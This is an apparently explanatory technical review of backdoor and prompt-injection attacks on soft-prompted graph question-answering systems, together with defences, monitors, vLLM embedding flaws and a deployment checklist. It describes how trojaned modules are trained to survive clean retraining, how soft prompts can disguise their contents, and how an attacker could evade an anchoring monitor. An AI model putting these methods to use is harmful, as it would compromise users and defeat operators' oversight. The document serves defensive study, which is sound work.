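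With a clean, fixed module, the attack ends there. In the trojaned setting, the attacker also trains the soft prompt module before releasing it, using the loss

L = α L_bd + β L_clean + γ [ 1 − cos(∇L_clean, ∇L_bd) ].

L_clean is the usual loss on correct answers. The last term is meant to help the backdoor survive if the user later trains the module on clean data. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor loss L_bd by about −η ∇L_bd · ∇L_clean. When the two gradients point in similar directions, this change is negative, so the user's training strengthens the backdoor instead of erasing it.

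### Results with a clean module

The main tests use two trigger entities from WebQSP and two from ComplexWebQuestions, a set of harder questions about Freebase. The researchers compare BadSKP with two text-only attacks. One adds a fixed instruction to each altered node, and the other uses gradients to find effective words. Both can add as many nodes as BadSKP.

The text-only attacks almost never caused refusals, and their highest success rate was 13%. BadSKP caused refusals on 93% to 100% of questions about the trigger entity with G-Retriever, and on 70% to 88% with GNP. The success rates for causing irrelevant answers were much closer.

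| System and attack | Switzerland | Chicago | Joe Biden | Cornell University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, fixed instruction | 62 | 33 | 56 | 56 |
| G-Retriever, optimised words | 62 | 51 | 60 | 46 |
| G-Retriever, BadSKP | 88 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| GNP, fixed instruction | 79 | 67 | 77 | 87 |
| GNP, optimised words | 75 | 80 | 88 | 87 |
| GNP, BadSKP | 90 | 80 | 91 | 90 |

On GNP, BadSKP tied with the better text-only attack for Chicago and led it by only three points for Joe Biden and Cornell. The claim that text-only attacks are largely ineffective against soft-prompted systems therefore holds for refusals but not for irrelevant answers.

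Some of these irrelevant answers may have nothing to do with an attack. The paper counts a success when a reply contains a target string, but an irrelevant answer has no fixed target string, so it is unclear what counted as a success. If any wrong answer counted, an attack that had no effect could still get a high success rate. G-Retriever got 45% of the clean Cornell questions wrong, and those questions don't involve the trigger entity. The optimised words had a reported success rate of 46% on the Cornell set. The paper gives no success rate for an unaltered graph. BadSKP's results on G-Retriever are well above these error rates, so this problem mostly affects the text-only attacks and GNP.

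The number of questions used to calculate each success rate is also uncertain. The researchers collected 300 question–answer pairs for each trigger entity, but each set probably includes questions about other entities. Without any attack, accuracy on unrelated questions differed between the Switzerland set (68%) and the Chicago set (73%), although both sets come from ComplexWebQuestions.

BadSKP lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by at most five points.

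### Results with a trojaned module

The trojaned tests cover only G-Retriever. After further training on clean data, BadSKP caused refusals on 87% to 100% of the trigger questions and irrelevant answers on 100% for all four entities. The text-only attacks caused no refusals, and they caused irrelevant answers on 28% to 69% of the trigger questions.

These results don't show that the backdoor in the module caused the refusals. Altering the graph had already caused refusals on at least 93% of the questions with a clean module. For Cornell, the refusal rate was lower with the trojaned module (87%) than with the clean one (97%). A better test would train a clean module on the same data and attack it with the same altered nodes. The paper also has no results without the gradient term, so we don't know how much that term helps the backdoor survive.

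The trojaned modules often gave less accurate answers even when the graph was unaltered. On the Switzerland set, the module trained for irrelevant answers scored 43%, and the clean module scored 68%. In the other seven comparisons, the trojaned module's accuracy ranged from ten points lower to one point higher. The later training may account for part of the loss, but a user who knew what score to expect might notice a 25-point drop.

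### Other encoders and backbones

The researchers also tried four graph encoders in G-Retriever, each with a clean module. CGCNN is a network originally designed for crystals. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Goal and attack | Graph convolutional network | Graph attention network | CGCNN | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, fixed instruction | 22 | 0 | 62 | 44 |
| Refusal, optimised words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
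| Refusal, BadSKP | 100 | 100 | 73 | 70 |
| Irrelevant answer, fixed instruction | 33 | 33 | 74 | 81 |
| Irrelevant answer, optimised words | 44 | 51 | 44 | 77 |
| Irrelevant answer, BadSKP | 92 | 88 | 70 | 70 |

With the graph transformer, both text-only attacks caused more irrelevant answers than BadSKP. With CGCNN, the fixed instruction also beat BadSKP, 74% to 70%. That result may be a copying error, because the entry has the same accuracy and success figures as the one for refusals, but swapped. Even without that result, the table contradicts the paper's statement that BadSKP remains "substantially stronger than the text-only baselines" across encoders.

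The refusal results are a bigger problem for semantic anchoring. A fixed instruction never caused a refusal with the graph attention network, but it caused refusals on 22% to 62% of questions with the other three encoders. A graph token therefore doesn't reliably protect the model from a planted instruction. The graph attention network's results match the main results for Chicago, so the main tests probably used the encoder that best resisted the fixed instruction, and this comparison seems to cover only one trigger entity.

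A constant prompt doesn't obviously explain the differences either. Di Francesco and colleagues found token collapse with three of these encoders and didn't test the fourth, CGCNN. The prompts the encoders learn could still differ in how strongly they keep the model on its task. Measuring the anchoring margin for each encoder would show whether it predicts resistance.

The comparison of backbones covers only refusals. BadSKP succeeded on 100% of questions with Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, 81% with Llama 3 8B and 80% with an 8B Mistral model. The fixed instruction never worked, while the optimised words worked on 55% of questions with Llama 3 8B and failed with the other three models.

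### How much of the effect comes from the token?

BadSKP changes both the prompt text and the graph token. The text-only attacks also change both, because the graph encoder receives vectors computed from the same node text. The attacks differ in how they choose the words, so comparing them doesn't show how much of BadSKP's success comes from the graph token.

The length of the added text could also affect the results. Sixteen altered nodes with 50 optimised tokens each add 800 tokens, but G-Retriever normally cuts the graph's text at 512 tokens and lists all the nodes before the edges. If the researchers kept that limit, the altered nodes could have pushed most or all of the edges out of the prompt. Some irrelevant answers might then come from missing facts rather than a steered token. The same problem could affect any attack that adds long text.

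The researchers could separate the two channels by pairing the altered text with a token from the clean graph, and the clean text with a token from the altered graph. They tried the first combination for the simple planted instruction, but report neither for BadSKP. If an altered token caused refusals with clean text, that would be strong evidence that the token can steer the model.

Token collapse doesn't rule out such an attack. In Di Francesco and colleagues' audit, replacing the node features barely changed G-Retriever's score, and doubling the part of the token that varies between graphs changed it by only 0.61 points on WebQSP. But an attacker who optimises the token can look for rare directions that affect the model far more than random changes do.

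Retrieval is also untested. The published procedure adds nodes to an already retrieved subgraph, whereas in normal use G-Retriever would first have to select those nodes from the full graph. Copies of the trigger entity's text may rank highly for questions about that entity, but the results don't show how many of the 15 nodes would be retrieved.

### Filtering out unlikely text

The researchers tested a defence that removes node text with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

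perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. Strings of unrelated words usually have much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences. BadSKP's search favours fluent wording, which makes its text harder to filter out.

The table shows BadSKP's results on G-Retriever with a clean module, in percent. Accuracy is for questions unrelated to the trigger entity.

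| Goal and trigger entity | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Switzerland | 66 | 40 | 93 | 79 |
| Refusal, Chicago | 71 | 45 | 100 | 92 |
| Refusal, Cornell University | 51 | 20 | 97 | 97 |
| Irrelevant answer, Switzerland | 68 | 40 | 88 | 90 |
| Irrelevant answer, Chicago | 71 | 43 | 88 | 100 |
| Irrelevant answer, Joe Biden | 65 | 37 | 95 | 91 |
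| Irrelevant answer, Cornell University | 51 | 30 | 100 | 90 |

The filter lowered accuracy by 21 to 31 points. It reduced attack success by at most 14 points, and in two cases the attack became more successful. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the filter removing legitimate node text that is short or doesn't form a natural sentence. Freebase has many such nodes, including records labelled only with a code.

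In the trojaned tests, the same kind of filter barely affected accuracy. For Switzerland and refusals, accuracy was 64% without the filter and 59% with it. For Joe Biden, the filter reduced attack success from 97% to 71% with refusals and from 100% to 86% with irrelevant answers. The paper doesn't explain why the filter reduced accuracy so much less in these tests. It uses one fixed threshold, so a developer can't tell whether a more lenient one would keep some protection and lose less accuracy.

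### Monitoring the anchor

The researchers also propose monitoring the model's hidden state while it runs. The monitor computes the cosine similarity between the final hidden state and each question token, and keeps the highest value. If this value falls below a threshold set on clean examples, the monitor flags the input as suspicious.

They report that the monitor detects poisoned inputs, reduces BadSKP's success and preserves most of the system's normal performance. They give no figures for these results, so readers can't judge how many attacks the monitor misses or how many ordinary questions it flags.

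They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the monitor. Such an attacker could add a term to the loss that keeps the final state similar to at least one of the question's tokens, which is all the monitor checks. This might be harder when the goal is an irrelevant answer, because the attack then aims for the negative of the normal state. If the normal state has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a token from the question, its exact negative has a similarity of −0.8 with that token. An attack that aims for a refusal doesn't have this conflict, because its target comes from other refused prompts.

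The monitor can be useful even if semantic anchoring is the wrong explanation, because an unusual hidden state can be a warning sign whatever caused it. But genuine refusals and questions that the graph can't answer might also produce unusual states, so a test of the monitor should include both.

### What the attacker needs to know

BadSKP's attacker needs white-box access, sample questions about the trigger entity, and the subgraphs for those questions. This worst case is plausible when a developer combines a public module with an open-weight backbone, because an attacker can download the same files. A company that trains its own module and keeps it private is harder to attack this way.

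The paper doesn't test whether altered nodes still work on a module other than the one used to optimise them, so its success rates don't show how much a private module would help. The attack by Zhao, Chen and colleagues offers a rough comparison, since their attacker had no access to the model. G-Retriever ranked one of the attacker's answers first on 15% of questions, although the attack had a different goal and added only false facts.

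The attacker also needs permission to change the graph. BadSKP adds nodes and rewrites the trigger entity's text. Zhao, Chen and colleagues limited their attacker to adding facts because many real knowledge graphs require extra permissions to edit or delete existing entries.

No independent team appears to have reproduced BadSKP or published a direct reply by early December 2026. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) presents related backdoor attacks on graph foundation models, which are pretrained for many different graph tasks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) studies a system that retrieves from a graph as text, and describes the graph as a second attack surface rather than a second line of defence. It also notes that researchers test each graph attack on its own setup with its own definition of success, so it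 is hard to tell whether BadSKP is more dangerous than attacks that only plant false facts.

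## Protecting and screening soft prompts before use

A downloaded soft prompt module is a file of numbers, with no text or rules for a developer to inspect. One way to examine it is to replace each vector with the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest, then read the result as text.

### Why the nearest words can mislead

This method can produce almost any text the prompt's maker chooses, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed with GPT-2 Large. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks and, at the same time, pulled the vectors towards a text that had nothing to do with the task. Their loss was

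L(P) = task loss(P) + γ ‖P − E(text)‖² / m,

where E(text) contains the word embeddings of the chosen text, m is the number of vectors and γ is 0.01. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. The table gives averages in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no chosen text | Accuracy, with chosen text | Word overlap with chosen text |
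|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| SUBJ (opinion or fact) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of question) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The words nearest to one soft prompt for grading film reviews exactly matched a line of C++ code. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, about as much as prompts whose nearest words were irrelevant to it.

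This happens because many different vectors share the same nearest word. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), and the nearest word is the one with the largest dot product. The vectors (5, 1) and (2, 1.9) both translate to "cat", but they are very different inputs to the backbone. Training can find a useful vector anywhere in the region that translates to "cat".

Short prompts were harder to disguise, and with only four vectors the overlap stayed below 60%. Prompts were easier to disguise in larger models, as the relative loss of accuracy on SST-2 fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but that trend gives no reason to expect prompts for current models to be easier to read.

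### What behavioural tests can show

Test questions show how a module performs on similar questions. If it gives no harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers to such questions is below about 0.3%.

Random testing can still miss a rare trigger. If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 questions, and one strange answer among that many would look like an ordinary mistake.

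Khashabi and colleagues describe a similar problem with a prompt that ranks job applications and treats a minority group unfairly. A customer who tests it on a few applications, none from that group, would see nothing wrong, and the words nearest to the prompt might describe a fair ranking.

Targeted tests are more efficient than random ones. A developer can write pairs of questions that differ only in a name, a group or an unusual word and should get the same kind of answer. In a graph system, the developer can also ask about every important entity, because an entity's name can serve as the trigger. These tests do not cover triggers that nobody thought of. Retraining the module from random values on trusted data is more reliable than any of these tests, and it takes little compute for a 20-vector prompt.

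### Servers that accept embeddings

Some servers let users send vectors instead of words, so users can send a soft prompt to a model running on someone else's machine. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, has this feature, and it has had several security flaws since late 2025.

The first, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), involved sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the nonzero numbers in a table and their positions. When vLLM expanded one into a full table, it did not check that the positions lay inside the table, because PyTorch, the library it runs on, leaves that check off by default. A malicious file could make the server write to the wrong part of its memory, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it.

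MITRE lists version 0.11.1 as the fix, but that version only switched the feature off by default. Operators who switched it back on were still at risk, according to a January advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check on positions. In June, the US National Vulnerability Database gave the incomplete fix its own entry, *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which lists crashes and possible memory corruption.

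Another flaw concerned embeddings of images and other non-text inputs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) reports that vLLM checked how many dimensions a tensor had but not the size of each one, so a model that expected vectors of width 4,096 could crash when given vectors of width 4,000. The developers fixed this in a code change that NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) also lists as a patch for the first flaw.

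OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), published in July, describes the most recent of these flaws. Anyone allowed to send requests could shut down the whole server by sending embeddings without text to certain models that take both images and text. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514* traces the crash to a line of code that assumed every request had text tokens. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw.

vLLM now also limits how much memory a user's embeddings can take up, with a default of 2 GiB. It checks the size before expanding a sparse tensor, because a file of a few hundred bytes can declare a table of hundreds of gigabytes. NVIDIA has a similar feature in its Dynamo server. It is off by default and accepts up to 10 MB, enough for about 1,200 vectors of width 4,096 at 16 bits per number. The vLLM developers still advise operators to enable embeddings only for trusted users, since a tensor of the wrong shape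 may crash the engine.

All these fixes concern the form of a tensor, but a trojaned prompt can have a valid form. Someone with write access to an open model's embeddings can defeat its safety training. A graph system can avoid most of this risk by accepting only text from users and computing the graph tokens on the operator's own machines.

### An extra prefix for each batch

Soft prompts can also protect a frozen model. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) describes an early method that adds a correction to a trained prefix while the model is in use.

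They first run the training examples through the model and record the activations at the answer position for those it classifies correctly. For each layer *j*, they find the few directions in which these activations vary most. A matrix Qⱼ projects any activation onto those directions. When a new batch of texts arrives, the system tunes an extra prefix P′, which it adds to the original one, to minimise

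L(P′) = Σⱼ ‖Hⱼ(I − Qⱼ)‖.

Here Hⱼ contains the new batch's activations, and multiplying by I − Qⱼ keeps only the part outside the usual directions. The sum covers the bottom three layers. The calculation doesn't need labels, so the system can run it on live inputs, with five or ten gradient steps per batch.

The table shows accuracy on film reviews (SST-2) and news articles (AG News) with GPT-2 Medium.

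| Change to the text | SST-2, ordinary prefix | SST-2, with extra prefix | AG News, ordinary prefix | AG News, with extra prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Substituted words | 16.6 | 50.4 | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Look-alike characters | 1.9 | 44.7 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| Paraphrase | 31.6 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| Altered words and characters | 8.8 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 51.8 |
| The same few words added to every text | 5.1 | 85.7 | 52.2 | 76.5 |

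The method does not reduce clean accuracy, but it takes extra time because every batch needs several backward passes through the frozen model. It was also less effective against added words when the system handled one text at a time, scoring 73.1% on SST-2 instead of 85.7%.

Yang and Liu compared the extra prefix with training on altered texts. After 100 passes over data that included substituted words, an ordinary prefix scored 56.6% against word substitution but only 7.9% against added words. The extra prefix raised those scores to 62.6% and 86.4%.

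Their main tests use standard attacks, not ones designed to get around the extra prefix. An attack designed to do that could exploit a gap in the loss. Suppose the usual activations lie along a horizontal line, with positive reviews near (3, 0) and negative ones near (−3, 0). If an attack moves a positive review to (3, 2), tuning can push it back towards the line, but if the attack moves it to (−3, 0), the review is still on the line, so the loss is zero and tuning doesn't correct the wrong answer.

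### Five vectors against prompt injection

A prompt injection attack hides an instruction in material a model reads during a task, such as a web page or a node in a knowledge graph. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains five vectors to go in front of the input and make frozen models ignore these instructions. A model's publisher would release the vectors with the model, and developers could leave them out when an application reads only trusted material.

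Training uses the ordinary prompt-tuning loss on 51,000 examples, each consisting of a user's instruction followed by some data. Half of the examples are clean, and the other half have an extra instruction hidden in the data. The target is always the undefended model's answer to the clean version, so the vectors learn to keep the model's usual answer when an injection is present. Training took an hour on four graphics processors.

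The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four models with seven or eight billion parameters. An attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instruction. The last column shows results for full fine-tuning with the same loss.

| Test | No defence | DefensiveTokens | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (print a fixed word) | 74.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| SEP (answer an extra question) | 79.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
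| TaskTracker (31,000 varied cases) | 27.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CyberSecEval2 (55 cases) | 40.5 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| InjecAgent (call a harmful tool) | 26.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, attack optimised against the defence | 95.2 | 48.8 | 28.8 |

A written reminder to ignore instructions in the data did almost nothing by comparison, leaving the TaskTracker success rate at 27.2%.

The last row matters most for security. It covers an attacker who knows the five vectors and uses gradients through the whole system to choose the injected text. These attacks succeeded between 24.6% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 73.6% on Qwen2.5, so the defence makes a determined attack harder but doesn't stop it. The attacker needs white-box access, which is easy to get when both the model and the vectors are public.

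The vectors hardly changed ordinary performance. The four models' answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 29.8% of comparisons without the vectors and 29.7% with them. On SEP, the win rate against Llama 3's answers fell from 52.3% to 51.1%.

The results depended heavily on the training settings. With a single vector on Llama 3.1, a learning rate of 0.1 cut attack success on AlpacaFarm to 0.5%, while 0.01 left it at 71.6%. Placing five vectors at the end of the input instead of the front stopped the attacks but lowered the win rate from 28.5% to 5.1%, too low for the model to be useful.

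The finished vectors are much larger in magnitude than word embeddings. In Llama 3.1, the absolute values of the numbers in a word embedding add up to about 34, compared with about 4,332 for a DefensiveToken. G-Retriever's graph tokens are also much larger than word embeddings. A screening rule that rejects unusually large vectors would therefore reject many legitimate soft prompts.

Chen and colleagues designed the vectors for a trustworthy user who asks about untrustworthy data, and they don't claim protection against a malicious user. They didn't combine the vectors with graph tokens. Separately trained prefixes can interfere with each other, so the combination would need its own test. A graph system would also have to put the graph's text in the data part of the prompt, where the model has learned to ignore instructions.

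### Prompts inside a frozen retriever

The third defence protects systems that search a database of captioned images. It works one step earlier, when the system chooses which documents to show the model. An attacker can change an image's pixels in ways people won't notice but that move its vector close to those of likely questions. The system then retrieves the image and its caption, which contains an instruction to give a wrong answer.

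*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds trained vectors to every layer of the frozen image and text encoders. Each layer processes its own vectors along with the input and then discards them, so the input doesn't get longer from layer to layer. The first third of the layers get one vector each, the middle third two, and the last third four. Together, the vectors add less than 1% to the number of parameters.

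Training alternates between an attacker and a defender. For each question *q*, the attacker builds fake documents that the current encoder rates as very similar to *q*, choosing the caption from a set of templates and then adjusting the pixels by gradient steps. The defender updates the prompt vectors to push the fakes down the ranking. The main part of its loss is

L_rank = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/0.07) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/0.07) + Σ exp(s(q, d)/0.07) ) ],

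where s is cosine similarity, d⁺ is a genuine document, and the sum runs over the fakes and the documents that belong to other questions. If the genuine document has a similarity of 0.8 and a single fake has 0.9, the loss is about 1.64. Pushing the fake down to 0.6 reduces it to 0.06. A second term does the same with questions and documents swapped. A third penalises any movement of clean vectors away from where the original encoder put them.

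The table gives results in percent. Only the first type of attack appeared in training. "Unchanged answers" is the share of answers under attack that match those of a system with no fake documents.

| Attack and dataset | Fake in top three, before | Fake in top three, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Unchanged answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of image, Places365 | 88.1 | 7.0 | 81.2 | 6.7 | 93.2 |
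| One class of image, ImageNet | 88.8 | 5.4 | 62.7 | 4.4 | 95.4 |
| All questions, WebQA | 94.0 | 0.6 | 87.0 | 0.6 | 80.2 |
| One question, InfoSeek | 100 | 18.0 | 60.0 | 12.0 | 70.0 |

The paper describes the loss of retrieval quality as close to zero, which fits the first two rows but not WebQA. Attacks on WebQA almost never succeeded, but a fifth of the answers changed. The retrieved documents also kept only 69.5% of the relevance that the original encoder assigned to the documents it retrieved itself. Strict text matching may explain some of the changed answers, but probably not the drop in relevance.

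The defence also slows queries. The average query on Places365 took 6.7 seconds instead of 3.6, although an older defence, RoCLIP, took 11.1. The database's vectors can be computed in advance, but each new query still has to go through the modified encoder.

Liu and colleagues trained DSPrompt against an adaptive attacker, but they built the test images with the procedures from the original attack papers. For the attack on one class of image, they used a stronger version that the original paper introduced to get past RoCLIP. They report no attack optimised against the finished DSPrompt encoder. An optimised attack on DefensiveTokens raised attack success on AlpacaFarm from 1.7% to 48.8%, so DSPrompt's low figures may also rise under a similar test.

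The same alternating training might protect a graph system's retriever, which also compares vectors. The attacker in training would have to choose words instead of adjusting pixels. *DSPrompt* includes no experiments on graphs.

### An acceptance check for a graph question-answering system

Suppose a company wants to use a system like G-Retriever to answer questions about its suppliers. It has downloaded the backbone and the soft prompt module, suppliers can edit parts of the knowledge graph, and staff send questions through an internal server. The company could run the following checks in order before using the system.

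| Step | Check | Part covered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the downloaded files with the publishers' checksums, load them in a format that can't run code, and check the shape of every tensor | Released module and backbone, as files | Anything the publishers themselves put in the weights |
| 2 | Measure accuracy on the company's own questions, then run the token-replacement audit | Usefulness of the module | Hidden behaviour on rare inputs |
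| 3 | Inspect the training data and retrain the module from random values, including the graph encoder | Released module, training data | Poisoned examples that the inspection missed; the backbone |
| 4 | Scan the backbone with a tool such as LMSanitator, and compare its answers with those of a backbone from another publisher | Released backbone | Backdoors of a kind the scan doesn't look for; models larger than those it was built for |
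| 5 | Ask about every important supplier, using pairs of questions that differ in one detail | Module and backbone together | Triggers nobody thought of |
| 6 | Alter node text and edges in a copy of the graph, and shuffle any list of candidate answers | Node text, edges, label list | Attacks stronger than the ones tried |
| 7 | Plant false facts, instructions and optimised text in the copy, then run the whole system, including retrieval | Retrieved knowledge graph | Attacks optimised with more time or better methods |
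| 8 | Update the server, block embeddings from users, and send malformed requests to a test machine | Serving endpoint | Unknown software flaws; stolen staff accounts |

Step 2 comes early because it can make the downloaded module unnecessary. If the average token works as well as the real one, the company can train a constant vector of its own and drop the graph encoder. The graph then no longer affects the model through the encoder, but its text still goes into the prompt. Since nobody has shown whether a constant vector resists planted instructions, step 7 is still necessary.

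If step 3 is too expensive, the company can train the downloaded module further on clean data. This is much weaker protection, because attackers can design a backdoor to survive further training, like the one in the trojaned graph prompts.

If the system fails in step 6 or 7, it needs a defence and then a second round of tests by someone who knows how that defence works. GaLGuard can repair altered text before it filters edges, while GPromptShield is relevant only if the company also tunes a graph prompt on labelled nodes. The company would need to test DefensiveTokens together with the graph token. A monitor of anchoring strength has no published error rates, so the company would have to measure them itself.

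The company should set its pass marks before it sees any results. For instance, it could require that 200 questions with planted instructions produce no successful attack, which would mean the success rate for that kind of attack is probably below 1.5%. The pass mark for accuracy should allow for small differences between runs of the same system.

A later change requires repeating the steps it affects. A new backbone requires all eight because the module has to be retrained for it. A server update requires only step 8, and a large batch of supplier edits requires steps 5 to 7 for the entities they affect.
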